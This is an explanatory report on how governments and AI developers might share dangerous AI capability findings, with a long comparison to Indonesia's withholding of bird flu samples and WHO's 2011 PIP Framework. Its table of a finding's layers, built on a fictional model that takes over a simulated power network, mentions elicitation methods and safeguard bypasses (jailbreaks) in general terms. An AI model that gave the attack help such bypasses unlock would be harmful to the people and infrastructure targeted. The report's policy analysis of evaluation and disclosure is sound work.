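# International sharing of dangerous AI capability findings and the demand for reciprocity

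## What a dangerous-capability finding is and who holds it

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can materially help cause large-scale harm, such as a break-in at a power company or the making of a biological weapon. The finding includes the methods and details behind that evidence. AI companies test their models for such abilities before release, and a few governments run their own tests. The results matter to other countries because a model that can attack one country's networks can attack another's. Governments have no general agreement on who must share findings, with whom, or in return for what. They have argued about much the same question over virus samples since 2007.

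The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls dangerous AI abilities "capabilities of concern". Its March 2025 notice, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, defines them as those that "have the potential to cause large-scale harm to society". Its examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy (a model's capacity to act without human direction).

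The definition leaves open how large the harm must be and how much the model must add to what a person could do without it. In interviews for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, many experts independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. The proposal warns that companies may report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they fear that a report will fall outside legal protections. Two governments could also promise to share every dangerous finding and then disagree in good faith about whether a particular finding qualified.

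### The layers of a finding

A finding has several parts, and its holder can share one without the others. In a fictional example, a national AI institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models) examines an unreleased model named Heron. Its evaluators build a copy of an electricity company's computer network and instruct Heron to take control of it. Heron fails in all of its first 20 attempts. The evaluators then give it better software tools and let several copies of it work together, and it succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts. It also discovers 11 previously unknown faults in control software that real electricity companies use.

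| Layer | In the Heron case | Use for defence | Use for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Heron can take over a power company's network | A ministry warns operators and brings forward upgrades | Attackers learn that the attempt is worth making |
| Test score | 14 successes in 20 attempts | Officials compare models and follow the trend | Attackers learn which model to steal or misuse |
| Tasks | The copied network and the goals Heron had to reach | Another institute runs the same test on other models | A developer trains a model on the tasks to improve its attacks |
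| Elicitation method (the prompting, tools and training that bring out the most a model can do) | The tools and teamwork that raised the score from 0 to 14 | Other evaluators reproduce the result and stop underrating the models they test | Attackers get the same performance, perhaps from a different model |
| Safeguard bypass (a way past a model's refusals, often called a jailbreak) | A form of words that makes Heron help with an attack it should refuse | The developer closes the gap, and other developers check their own models | Once Heron is on sale, any customer can get the forbidden help |
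| List of flaws found | The eleven software faults | Software makers and operators repair them | Attackers exploit them with no AI at all |
| Access to the model | An account without safeguards, or a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Defenders run their own tests and search their own systems for faults | The recipient launches attacks, or loses the copy to someone who will |

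The parts of a finding that most help a defender also tend to be the ones that most help an attacker. A warning about power networks might persuade a minister to spend money, but an engineer needs the list of faults to repair them, and an attacker who steals that list needs little else.

This problem is generally called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Even a headline can create some risk, because it can draw attention to a form of misuse that few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the parts of a biological test by how widely each should be shared. The research question, the general method and the main findings in outline can be made public. Detailed methods and results should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and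 other developers. Specific model vulnerabilities should be shared only with the few parties who can act on them, at least until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

These tiers depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall level of risk. Outsiders therefore learn the least about the most worrying findings. This secrecy is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but a foreign government cannot easily distinguish it from secrecy for commercial or strategic advantage.

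Experts disagree about how widely to share elicitation methods. Many of those the Frontier Model Forum consulted would publish them, but others would not, so the Forum settled on sharing them within trusted networks. It suggested that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked methods could help malicious actors draw out the same abilities that a test had exposed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would keep fine-tuning techniques (ways of training a finished model further) out of reports even to the US government, because thieves could use them to build competing systems. Yet elicitation alone accounts for the difference between Heron never succeeding and Heron succeeding in 14 out of 20 attempts. If a government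 receives only the score, and a similar model then fails the government's own test, it cannot know whether that model is harmless or the test was weak.

A recipient with access to the model could investigate for itself, and how much it could learn would depend on the kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings. Each increase in access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but also exposes more about the model. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's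 size and design from the probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain the risks of exposure with confidentiality agreements, audit trails and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers. These measures suit a company and an evaluator under contract, but a confidentiality agreement gives weaker protection against a foreign state, which a company would struggle to sue.

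Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, divided a finding in this way in December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They assured the public that there was no immediate threat and supported the government's call to move faster to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the findings had been kept secret for months and that US intelligence officials feared, among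 other things, that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

Five months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open about similar research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the details were of little use to an attacker. The December weaknesses are harder to neutralise. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027, and an attacker who had the methods could use them against anyone who takes longer.

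### Sharing, reporting and response

Proposals for moving findings between companies and governments often run together three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them:

- **Information sharing** is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge before anything has gone wrong. It runs in several directions, is usually voluntary and depends heavily on trust.
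- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened. It usually runs one way, from company to government, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under severe time pressure.

A dangerous-capability finding normally belongs under information sharing. Heron has attacked only a copy of a network, so there is no victim and, under most definitions, no incident. An international duty to report incidents would therefore miss most findings unless its drafters extended it to capabilities. The Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will limit what they tell the group. The Forum represents the companies that would carry this duty, so it has an interest in the argument, but the incentive it describes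 is real.

### Who holds findings

Developers are usually the first to know that a model has a dangerous capability, because they have the model before anyone else, can run it without safeguards and know how they trained it. Outside evaluators depend on the access developers give them. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's national AI institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

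The United States has unusually deep access to AI models compared with other governments. Its national AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

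Intelligence agencies also hold findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has a key role in the country's voluntary model-testing programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency wanted to see every model. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He names no source, and an outsider could hardly confirm the claim. If he is right, an agency whose work includes breaking into other countries' communications holds some of the most sensitive findings.

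Most governments have no leading AI developer on their territory and hold few findings or none. Thurnherr attributes the advantage of the British and American institutes largely to being in the same jurisdictions as the companies, which gives them more direct access to information. China also has advanced developers and presumably has findings of its own. A government outside this group can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but that is a poor substitute. Safeguards on the public version can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent enough test runs for a reliable result, as Charnock and colleagues point out. By then, everyone else who can pay for the model also has access to it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets out in detail how reports should get from developers to US agencies, but leaves sharing with other countries for later research.

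### Reciprocity and benefit-sharing

Governments that lack findings can ask for them as a matter of fairness or offer something in exchange. Reciprocity means giving on condition of getting something in return, either immediately by contract or later by expectation. For example, two institutes might swap test results on named models on the same day, or one might pass on a warning this year and trust its partner to do the same when it has a warning to share.

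In *Reciprocity in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1986) draws a related distinction between "specific" and "diffuse" reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equal value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners keep a looser account, may treat one another as a group, and rely on a sense of obligation. Keohane regards neither as a perfect formula for cooperation, and findings are awkward for both. Specific reciprocity requires a judgement of equal value, but nobody knows how many software faults a safeguard bypass is worth. The recipient also cannot judge a finding's value until it has seen it, and by then it already has the information. Deferred exchange requires trust because the party that moves first risks exploitation, as *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* observes. The risk is greater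 with information than with trade, because a state can restore a tariff if its partner cheats but cannot take back an elicitation method it has shared.

International law on biological materials seeks a fair return in a different way, through access and benefit-sharing. Under this principle, whoever receives a biological sample or its data owes the provider a share of what is made from it. The main legal basis is *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The article recognises states' sovereign rights over their natural resources and lets each government decide who may have access to its genetic resources. A foreign user needs the providing state's informed consent in advance, unless that state decides otherwise, and the two sides must agree terms. Member states must also take measures to share research results and commercial benefits fairly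 with the provider. Governments' right to control access is limited by their undertaking to make it easier for environmentally sound uses. A supplementary treaty, *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, describes fair benefit-sharing as one of the Convention's three core objectives. Article 15 does not cover findings about AI models, so a government that wants a share of them has to bargain for it.

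A virus sample is a useful comparison because it combines the same properties as a finding. A sample from a new outbreak gives early warning, and laboratories use it to identify the strain and begin work on a vaccine. It is also dangerous, because someone could grow or alter the virus, and it is commercially valuable to vaccine makers. The Heron finding would likewise warn electricity companies, help anyone who wanted to attack them and expose some of the developer's trade secrets. Whoever holds such material can ask for something in return for sharing it, as Indonesia did when it withheld bird flu samples because it had no assured access to the vaccines that companies made from them.

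## Indonesia withholds bird flu samples, 2006 to 2007

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to foreign laboratories. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it since 2003, and scientists feared that it would begin to spread easily between humans. By February 2007 Indonesia had recorded 63 deaths, more than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wanted a guarantee that Indonesians could get the vaccines that companies made from Indonesian viruses.

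### The influenza network before 2007

The World Health Organization (WHO) had coordinated the sharing of flu viruses since 1952. A national laboratory in each participating country tested patients with flu symptoms and sent some of the viruses it found to a WHO collaborating centre. Third World Network's *Sharing of Avian Influenza Viruses* (2007), a briefing by an advocacy group that backed Indonesia, reported that the laboratories sent about 2,000 viruses a year. It listed four centres, in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia.

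The centres compared the new viruses with earlier ones, checked them for drug resistance and updated the tests that other laboratories used. Twice a year, the network used this work to recommend which strains the next seasonal vaccine should protect against. When a virus seemed capable of causing a pandemic, the network's laboratories also prepared vaccine strains, typically by putting genes from the wild virus into a laboratory strain. Manufacturers received these vaccine strains free and used them to develop and produce vaccines.

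A country that sent a virus got the test results and shared in the worldwide warning system. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018) describes how this worked in the 1968 pandemic. The Hong Kong laboratory sent an unfamiliar virus to London, where scientists identified it as a new subtype. The London and Atlanta centres then distributed it to vaccine manufacturers and national laboratories. The sending country had no special claim on the vaccine and had to buy it like any other country.

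Countries sent samples to the network by custom, with no treaty or contract governing them, but companies that received material from the network often did sign contracts. In a March 2006 notice, WHO offered companies and others working on pandemic vaccines a vaccine strain made from an Indonesian virus, A/Indonesia/5/2005. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the Atlanta centre, had developed the strain. Recipients had to accept a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets terms for the use of a biological sample, although Indonesia had sent the original virus without one.

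### From complaint to partial resumption

*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008), which Supari co-authored, gave Indonesia's account of the dispute. According to a summary in CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the dispute began in April 2006. Foreign scientists were presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or even telling Indonesia, and others offered Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished.

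In May 2006 eight members of one family fell ill and seven died, raising fears that a pandemic had begun. Critics then attacked Indonesia for releasing genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. Indonesia responded by having its data placed in GenBank, a public database, but it also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases. It still sent the CDC samples for risk assessment and vaccine strains.

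Late that year, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to the network. Reuters' *Indonesia ban risks WHO flu protection system* (2007) named the company as CSL, which announced the vaccine in January 2007. Accounts differ on whether Indonesia stopped sharing samples in December 2006 or January 2007. On 7 February, Indonesia signed a preliminary agreement with Baxter, a US company, to provide samples in return for help with vaccine production. According to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007), Baxter said the deal would not prevent Indonesia from sharing samples with others.

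In a joint statement with WHO on 16 February, Indonesia agreed that free and rapid sharing of samples was necessary for global health security and said it would resume sharing. WHO supported Indonesia's talks with vaccine companies and promised to work on fairer distribution of pandemic vaccines (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia to resume sharing H5N1 samples with WHO*, 2007). The two sides disagreed almost at once about whether samples or vaccine access should come first. The legal scholar David Fidler noted that WHO's David Heymann hoped for samples within a week or two (*Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*, 2007). Supari said that sharing would restart only when a new system for access to vaccines was in place.

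After further talks in Jakarta in March, Supari announced that Indonesia would send samples immediately. News agencies reported that, in return, WHO would not give viruses to companies without the source country's permission. CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007) pointed out that WHO's own statement was weaker. In it, WHO promised to share viruses with manufacturers "after consultation with" the Indonesian ministry, which did not commit WHO to getting the ministry's permission.

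In May the dispute moved to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. Indonesia and other developing countries proposed a resolution on access to vaccines, while the United States proposed one on mechanisms for sharing viruses. A drafting group met behind closed doors for six days to reconcile the texts, according to Gerhardsen's *WHO moves closer to guidelines on avian flu sharing access* (2007). The Assembly adopted the result on 23 May. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008) reprints the resolution, which urges countries to share viruses promptly and recognises "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources". It asks WHO's director-general to set up an international vaccine stockpile, propose ways to share benefits fairly and convene a working group to draft standard terms for the transfer of viruses. The resolution was not binding and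 left all of these terms for later negotiation.

By June 2007, WHO had received only three samples from Indonesia that year, taken from two patients, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO working group grappling with virus-sharing issues* (2007). The working group met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree. In September, news reports said that Indonesia had sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali, but Indonesia did not drop its demands. At a larger meeting in Geneva in November, participants acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" in the network and called for a system to track where each virus went. *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Irwin, 2010) found that Indonesia sent the network no samples in 2009. In 2011, governments reached a settlement that tied the sharing of pandemic flu viruses to benefits such as vaccines.

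### Indonesia's case

Indonesia's most specific complaint was that WHO's laboratories had broken WHO's own rules. Under guidance from March 2005, the laboratories were to seek permission from the source country before publishing results, and "further distribution of viruses/specimens outside the network" was barred without permission. The March 2006 notice offered companies a strain made from an Indonesian virus without indicating that Indonesia had agreed.

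WHO could have argued that an engineered vaccine strain was no longer the virus that Indonesia had sent. The guidance listed the development of such strains among the purposes of sharing, but it did not say who could have them. Khor (2007), in *WHO admits patents taken on avian flu virus*, reported that when a participant at the Assembly asked whether laboratories had followed the guidance, Heymann instead replied that WHO had removed the document from its website and modified the guidelines. The new "best practices" told laboratories to provide vaccine strains to any manufacturer that asked. Khor wrote for a publication sympathetic to the developing countries, but the 2005 text supports their complaint. By withdrawing that text during the dispute, WHO also gave Indonesia little reason to trust the next set of rules.

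Heymann confirmed that patents on modified bird flu viruses existed. Third World Network found a US company's application that claimed genetic sequences from A/Indonesia/5/2005. Another application, from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, a WHO collaborating centre, covered a modified gene from a Vietnamese virus. These were applications, which patent offices might narrow or refuse. Edward Hammond, writing for the campaign group GRAIN, counted one international application for a flu vaccine with "H5N1" in its claims before 2006, five in 2006 and eleven in 2007. Hammond insisted that Indonesia had claimed no intellectual property of its own. That may be true of patents, but in February 2007 a senior Indonesian health official told the *Financial Times* that the government wanted to retain control of the intellectual property rights in the strain.

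Vaccine supply was the larger problem. WHO had estimated in 2006 that the world could produce 350 million doses of flu vaccine a year, enough to protect 175 million people if each needed two doses. Rich countries had already begun to reserve supplies. Switzerland ordered 8 million doses of an H5N1 vaccine, enough for one per resident. The United States paid the French company Sanofi Pasteur $117.9 million for vaccine based on an Indonesian strain, which Sanofi made from a seed virus that the CDC supplied. Seasonal flu vaccine cost $10 to $25 a dose in the United States, while health care spending in Indonesia averaged about $30 per person per year. Thailand's representative told WHO's Executive Board in January 2007 that in a pandemic the rich countries would "survive and we die".

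There were too few doses for everyone, so a lower price would not have solved this. The United States and Japan gave $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build their own vaccine production. But new factories would take years to help, and the grant did not end the standoff.

### The reply, and what the law required

Indonesia's critics replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without recent samples, laboratories might miss a mutation that helped the virus spread between people or resist the drugs doctors would use first. CSL warned that vaccine development would slow. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic during the dispute, but nobody could have known that in advance.

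The US delegation also argued that withholding flu viruses would violate the revised International Health Regulations, a WHO treaty on the spread of disease, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, took a similar view. The treaty had undergone a major revision in 2005, which would take effect in June 2007. Indonesia countered by citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets governments control access to their genetic resources.

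Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, tested both positions and found no older rule that obliged Indonesia to share. The network was not based on a treaty, and the previous health regulations did not cover influenza. A long-standing practice can become binding custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to, and countries had shared flu viruses for decades with hardly any reference to law.

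The revised regulations require governments to give WHO "public health information" about events that might become international emergencies, but they don't define the phrase. The American reading was that this must include samples, because WHO cannot properly assess a dangerous virus without them. Indonesia's reading was that "information" means facts such as case numbers and laboratory results. The regulations mention biological substances separately, in an article on making their transport easier. Negotiators had also considered requiring states to hand over samples after a suspected deliberate release, but left that clause out.

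Indonesia had the stronger argument. Fidler himself concluded in February 2007 that withholding samples would not violate the regulations, although in 2008 he set out both readings and treated the question as unresolved. The regulations were not in force when Indonesia stopped sharing. At most, Indonesia had a duty not to defeat their purpose before they took effect, and a breach of that duty is hard to prove when the text never clearly requires countries to share samples.

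Scholars disagree about the biodiversity argument. Fidler thought that Indonesia was stretching the Convention, which was drafted to help countries conserve and profit from their plants and animals. Indonesia was trying to eradicate H5N1, which had entered from outside and did not depend on the country's care. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, answered that viruses are "unequivocally" genetic resources under the Convention, whether or not they ought to be, because the treaty's definition covers microbial material with genes and actual or potential value. Rourke also pointed out that the member states excluded human genetic material in 1995, although it fitted the same definition, and could have excluded dangerous viruses too but did not.

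Fidler suggested that a duty to share samples for risk assessment could coexist with separate negotiations over vaccines. Indonesia proposed something close to this in November 2007, with a standard contract for each sample that would allow diagnostic use and require the source country's permission for commercial use. The United States objected that the benefit-sharing terms Indonesia wanted would discourage companies from developing new vaccine technology. Because the same virus is used for both risk assessment and vaccine development, a country that shares it for surveillance has little left to bargain with unless the contract is enforceable.

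Fidler concluded that the competing interpretations might matter less than the fact that Indonesia had the viruses, and those who wanted them would have to bargain. Experts had recognised the need for better access to vaccines well before 2006, but Indonesia's refusal to share samples put that need at the centre of WHO's negotiations.

### Earlier refusals

The claim that a virus belongs to the state where scientists collect it became known as "viral sovereignty". Rourke traces the phrase to a 2008 article by Richard Holbrooke and Laurie Garrett, who condemned Indonesia's position. Rourke argues that Indonesia was not the first country to act on the idea or to complain about unfair treatment.

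Her first example is SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. When Taiwanese scientists asked WHO for Chinese virus samples, WHO reportedly told them to ask China. Japanese researchers complained in 2004 of delays in getting flu viruses from South Korea. In 2005 *Nature* reported that Asian countries were failing or refusing to share H5N1 samples, and implied that Vietnam feared losing control of its information. China also held back flu samples, and resumed sharing in 2006 after Chan said she would urge it to. Several of these governments felt, as Indonesia later did, that foreign scientists took the credit for work on their viruses.

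The examples are not equally strong. WHO had political reasons to avoid getting involved between China and Taiwan, and it denied that Vietnam or any other affected country had refused to share human samples. Vietnamese officials also disputed the *Nature* report, but they spoke of sharing information, which may not have included viruses. China's case is clearer, but its refusal was only partial. According to *Viral Sovereignty or Sequence Etiquette?*, a study of Asian virus research, Chinese laboratories freely shared genetic sequences even when they would not ship the viruses. Together, the cases support Rourke's point that governments already controlled samples in practice. Indonesia's innovation was to defend that control with an international treaty and to demand a share of the benefits for developing countries generally.

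### What a country gains by withholding

An example shows why a government might refuse to share even though it benefits from sharing. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A source country discovers a new flu strain. Analysis by foreign laboratories would be worth 10 to it, and a guaranteed share of the vaccine would be worth 50. Other countries value access to the virus at 200 and would lose 50 by giving up that share of the vaccine. If the source country publicly refuses to share, it loses 5 through diplomatic trouble.

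| Outcome | Source country | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| It shares freely | 10 | 200 |
| It refuses and never gets a deal | −5 | 0 |
| It refuses, then shares in return for guaranteed vaccine | 55 | 150 |
| It shares from the start under an enforceable promise of vaccine | 60 | 150 |

A permanent refusal is the worst outcome for everybody, so refusing makes sense for the source country only as a way to win a deal. If the probability of winning one is *p*, refusing is worth 55*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, compared with 10 for sharing freely. The government therefore has a reason to withhold samples if it thinks the chance of a deal is above one in four.

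An enforceable promise removes that reason to withhold the virus, because the source country gets 60 without a dispute. Other countries get 50 less than under free sharing, but far more than if the source country didn't share the virus. The combined benefit is 210 under both free sharing and the enforceable promise.

A promise that nobody can enforce is worth much less. Once the other countries have the virus, they can save 50 by keeping the vaccine for themselves. If the source country sees only a one-in-five chance that they will keep their word, the promise is worth 10 + (0.2 × 50), or 20. Indonesia's experience with the 2005 guidance gave it reason to doubt such promises. It had some protection, because flu viruses keep changing and laboratories would soon need new samples.

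The strength of the threat also depends on how much the others need this particular virus. If a neighbouring country freely shares a similar strain worth 170 to them, the source country's virus adds only 30, so they will not give up vaccine worth 50 to get it. They can let the source country refuse, which leaves it with −5. It might still obtain something worth less than 30 to them, such as laboratory equipment or training.

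In an ordinary flu season, one country's refusal to share samples makes little difference because many others send similar viruses. In 2006, however, Indonesia's human H5N1 cases rose to 55, from 19 in 2005, and the share of patients who died rose from 63 to 80 per cent. In 18 per cent of cases, investigators could not tell whether the patient had been in contact with sick or dead birds, which raised the possibility that people were infecting one another. Rourke argues that Indonesia was therefore the probable starting point of the next pandemic, which gave it leverage it had previously lacked.

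That leverage had limits. Companies already had the 2005 strain, and Indonesia could not take it back. In a study by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, a vaccine based on a Vietnamese strain protected 22 of 23 animals against an Indonesian one. Hammond observed that laboratories were increasingly able to build flu genes from published sequences, without receiving a sample. Indonesia could still withhold its newest viruses, which scientists needed to tell whether H5N1 was becoming more dangerous to people. Similarly, a government that withholds an AI finding can demand little from countries that can test the same model and find the same software faults themselves.

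## The 2011 flu agreement that tied viruses to vaccines

On 16 April 2011, negotiators in Geneva finished an agreement on sharing pandemic flu viruses. Indonesia's refusal to share samples had led to the talks four years earlier. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 24 May as the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under it, countries send their pandemic flu viruses to the WHO influenza network, and companies that receive those viruses promise the WHO vaccines, medicines or technology in return. Third World Network, which had backed Indonesia, called the deal precedent-setting because it put a duty on the drug industry, but also saw several shortcomings.

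WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) does not bind governments and has no threat of sanctions behind it, according to *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law*. Its legal force comes from two standard contracts in its annexes. The first, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1), applies between laboratories inside the network. The second, SMTA2, is between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives a virus.

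### What countries send

The Framework covers H5N1 and other flu viruses "with human pandemic potential". A virus qualifies if it has infected people and its haemagglutinin, a surface protein, differs enough from those of seasonal strains to suggest that the virus could cause a pandemic. The contracts apply to patient specimens, the viruses that laboratories grow from them, and the vaccine strains that the network's laboratories engineer from those viruses. WHO can therefore no longer argue that a modified strain falls outside the terms on which a country sent the original, a point that its 2005 guidance had left open.

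Governments "should" send material from every human case, as far as feasible, to a WHO laboratory of their choice. A country that sends material consents to the laboratory passing it on under the two contracts. A country may also give the virus directly to a company, as Indonesia planned to do with Baxter, if the network gets the same material as a priority.

### The contract between laboratories

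A laboratory accepts SMTA1 by joining the network or staying in it, so nobody has to negotiate or sign anything when a new virus appears. A laboratory that sends a virus agrees that every other laboratory in the network may use it on the same terms, and that outsiders may have it once they have signed SMTA2.

Several clauses respond to Indonesia's complaints about foreign scientists. A laboratory that receives a virus must actively seek to involve scientists from the country of origin in its research and in preparing papers, and must credit their contribution. Neither side "should" seek intellectual property rights over the material, which is weaker than a ban and does not affect patents obtained before the Framework. SMTA2 has no equivalent clause, so a vaccine company may still patent what it develops from the virus.

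If two laboratories have a dispute, they first negotiate, and either can then take it to WHO's director-general, who may recommend a solution. After a serious breach, the director-general can suspend or revoke a laboratory's WHO status. Either penalty would hurt a leading research centre but would not compensate the country that supplied the virus.

WHO also runs a public online system that records where each sample goes, as the 2007 Geneva meeting had requested. Laboratories that analyse a virus must send a summary of their results to the country of origin. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, each shipment carries a notice that the recipient must sign SMTA2. In a pandemic emergency, the director-general may relax the recording rules for the pandemic strain so that paperwork doesn't slow the laboratories. A country could then lose track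 of its virus when it is most valuable.

### What a manufacturer promises

A company that makes flu vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

| Option | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| A1 | Donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced |
| A2 | Reserve at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, as it is produced, for WHO at affordable prices |
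| A3 | Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine at affordable prices |
| A5 | License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties |
| A6 | License its technology free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO |

A footnote allows WHO to negotiate the 10 per cent to anything from 5 to 20 per cent. Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one commitment from a similar list. Universities and other research bodies only have to consider contributing. By WHO's count, 29 of 76 had offered something, usually training for laboratory staff. Unlike SMTA1, the contract with outsiders provides for binding arbitration if negotiation fails to settle a dispute.

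Suppose that a fictional manufacturer, Alder, receives a virus from the network and signs. Some years later a flu pandemic begins, and Alder makes 200 million doses of vaccine over ten months, at an even 20 million a month. What it owes depends on the options it chose:

| Alder's commitments | Gifts to WHO | Reserved for WHO to buy | Left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate 10% and reserve 10% | 20 million | 20 million | 160 million |
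| Donate 5% and reserve 5% | 10 million | 10 million | 180 million |
| Reserve 10% and license technology (A5) | 0 | 20 million | 180 million |
| License technology in both ways (A5 and A6) | 0 | 0 | 200 million |

In the first case, WHO gets 2 million free doses each month and the right to buy 2 million more. The contract promises a share of production in "real time", so WHO gets its share as the vaccine is made. If Alder could fill its other orders first, WHO would get nothing until the ninth month.

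WHO or the receiving countries would still have to pay for the reserved doses. At an invented price of $5 a dose, Alder's 20 million would cost $100 million. The model contract does not define "affordable", and a company can meet the menu's terms without giving any vaccine away, as the last two rows show. Much therefore depends on how hard WHO bargains before it signs. WHO has the most leverage while the company still needs the virus.

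### The annual payment

Manufacturers that use the network also pay a yearly "partnership contribution", whether or not there is a pandemic. The Framework sets the total at half the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, which makes the companies' share roughly $28 million a year.

*Balancing Innovation and Equity*, an article sympathetic to the manufacturers, explains that each company's payment depends on its sales of seasonal flu vaccine and can reach millions of dollars for the largest sellers. The article adds that payment is not obligatory, although most manufacturers pay. WHO has collected $350 million since the first payments fell due in 2012. The original formula implied $28 million a year, or about $395 million for 2012 to 2025, so WHO has received nearly nine-tenths of that amount.

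WHO divides the money three ways, according to the 2024 progress report on its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. One part helps countries prepare for a pandemic, another pays for the response when one comes, and the rest supports the office that runs the Framework. The director-general decides how to spend the money with advice from 18 experts, drawn from three countries in each of WHO's six regions. Manufacturers may comment on draft spending plans, but some feel WHO takes too little notice of them.

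### How the 2009 pandemic affected the terms

A new H1N1 flu virus began to spread around the world in the spring of 2009, while governments were still negotiating. They had already agreed on most of the Framework by then, according to a progress document that WHO prepared for the 2010 Assembly. But they had not settled the standard contract and its annex, so what companies would owe was still undecided.

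During the H1N1 pandemic, some countries were reluctant to share strains unless they could expect affordable vaccine, according to *Global health landscape challenges triggered by COVID-19*. In the final text of the agreement, governments acknowledged "with serious concern" that the world could not make enough flu vaccine and that some countries could neither produce nor afford it.

It is harder to show that the pandemic changed particular clauses. The most likely one is the promise of a percentage of vaccine production. The Framework also calls for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic begins. That stockpile would have been little use against H1N1. A share of whatever vaccine a company makes is useful against any strain, which would have been an obvious attraction after 2009,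 but the text contains no explanation for the choice. Other parts seem to have changed little, and one clause in the 2011 agreement still includes a request for proposals in time for the 2010 Assembly.

### Results so far

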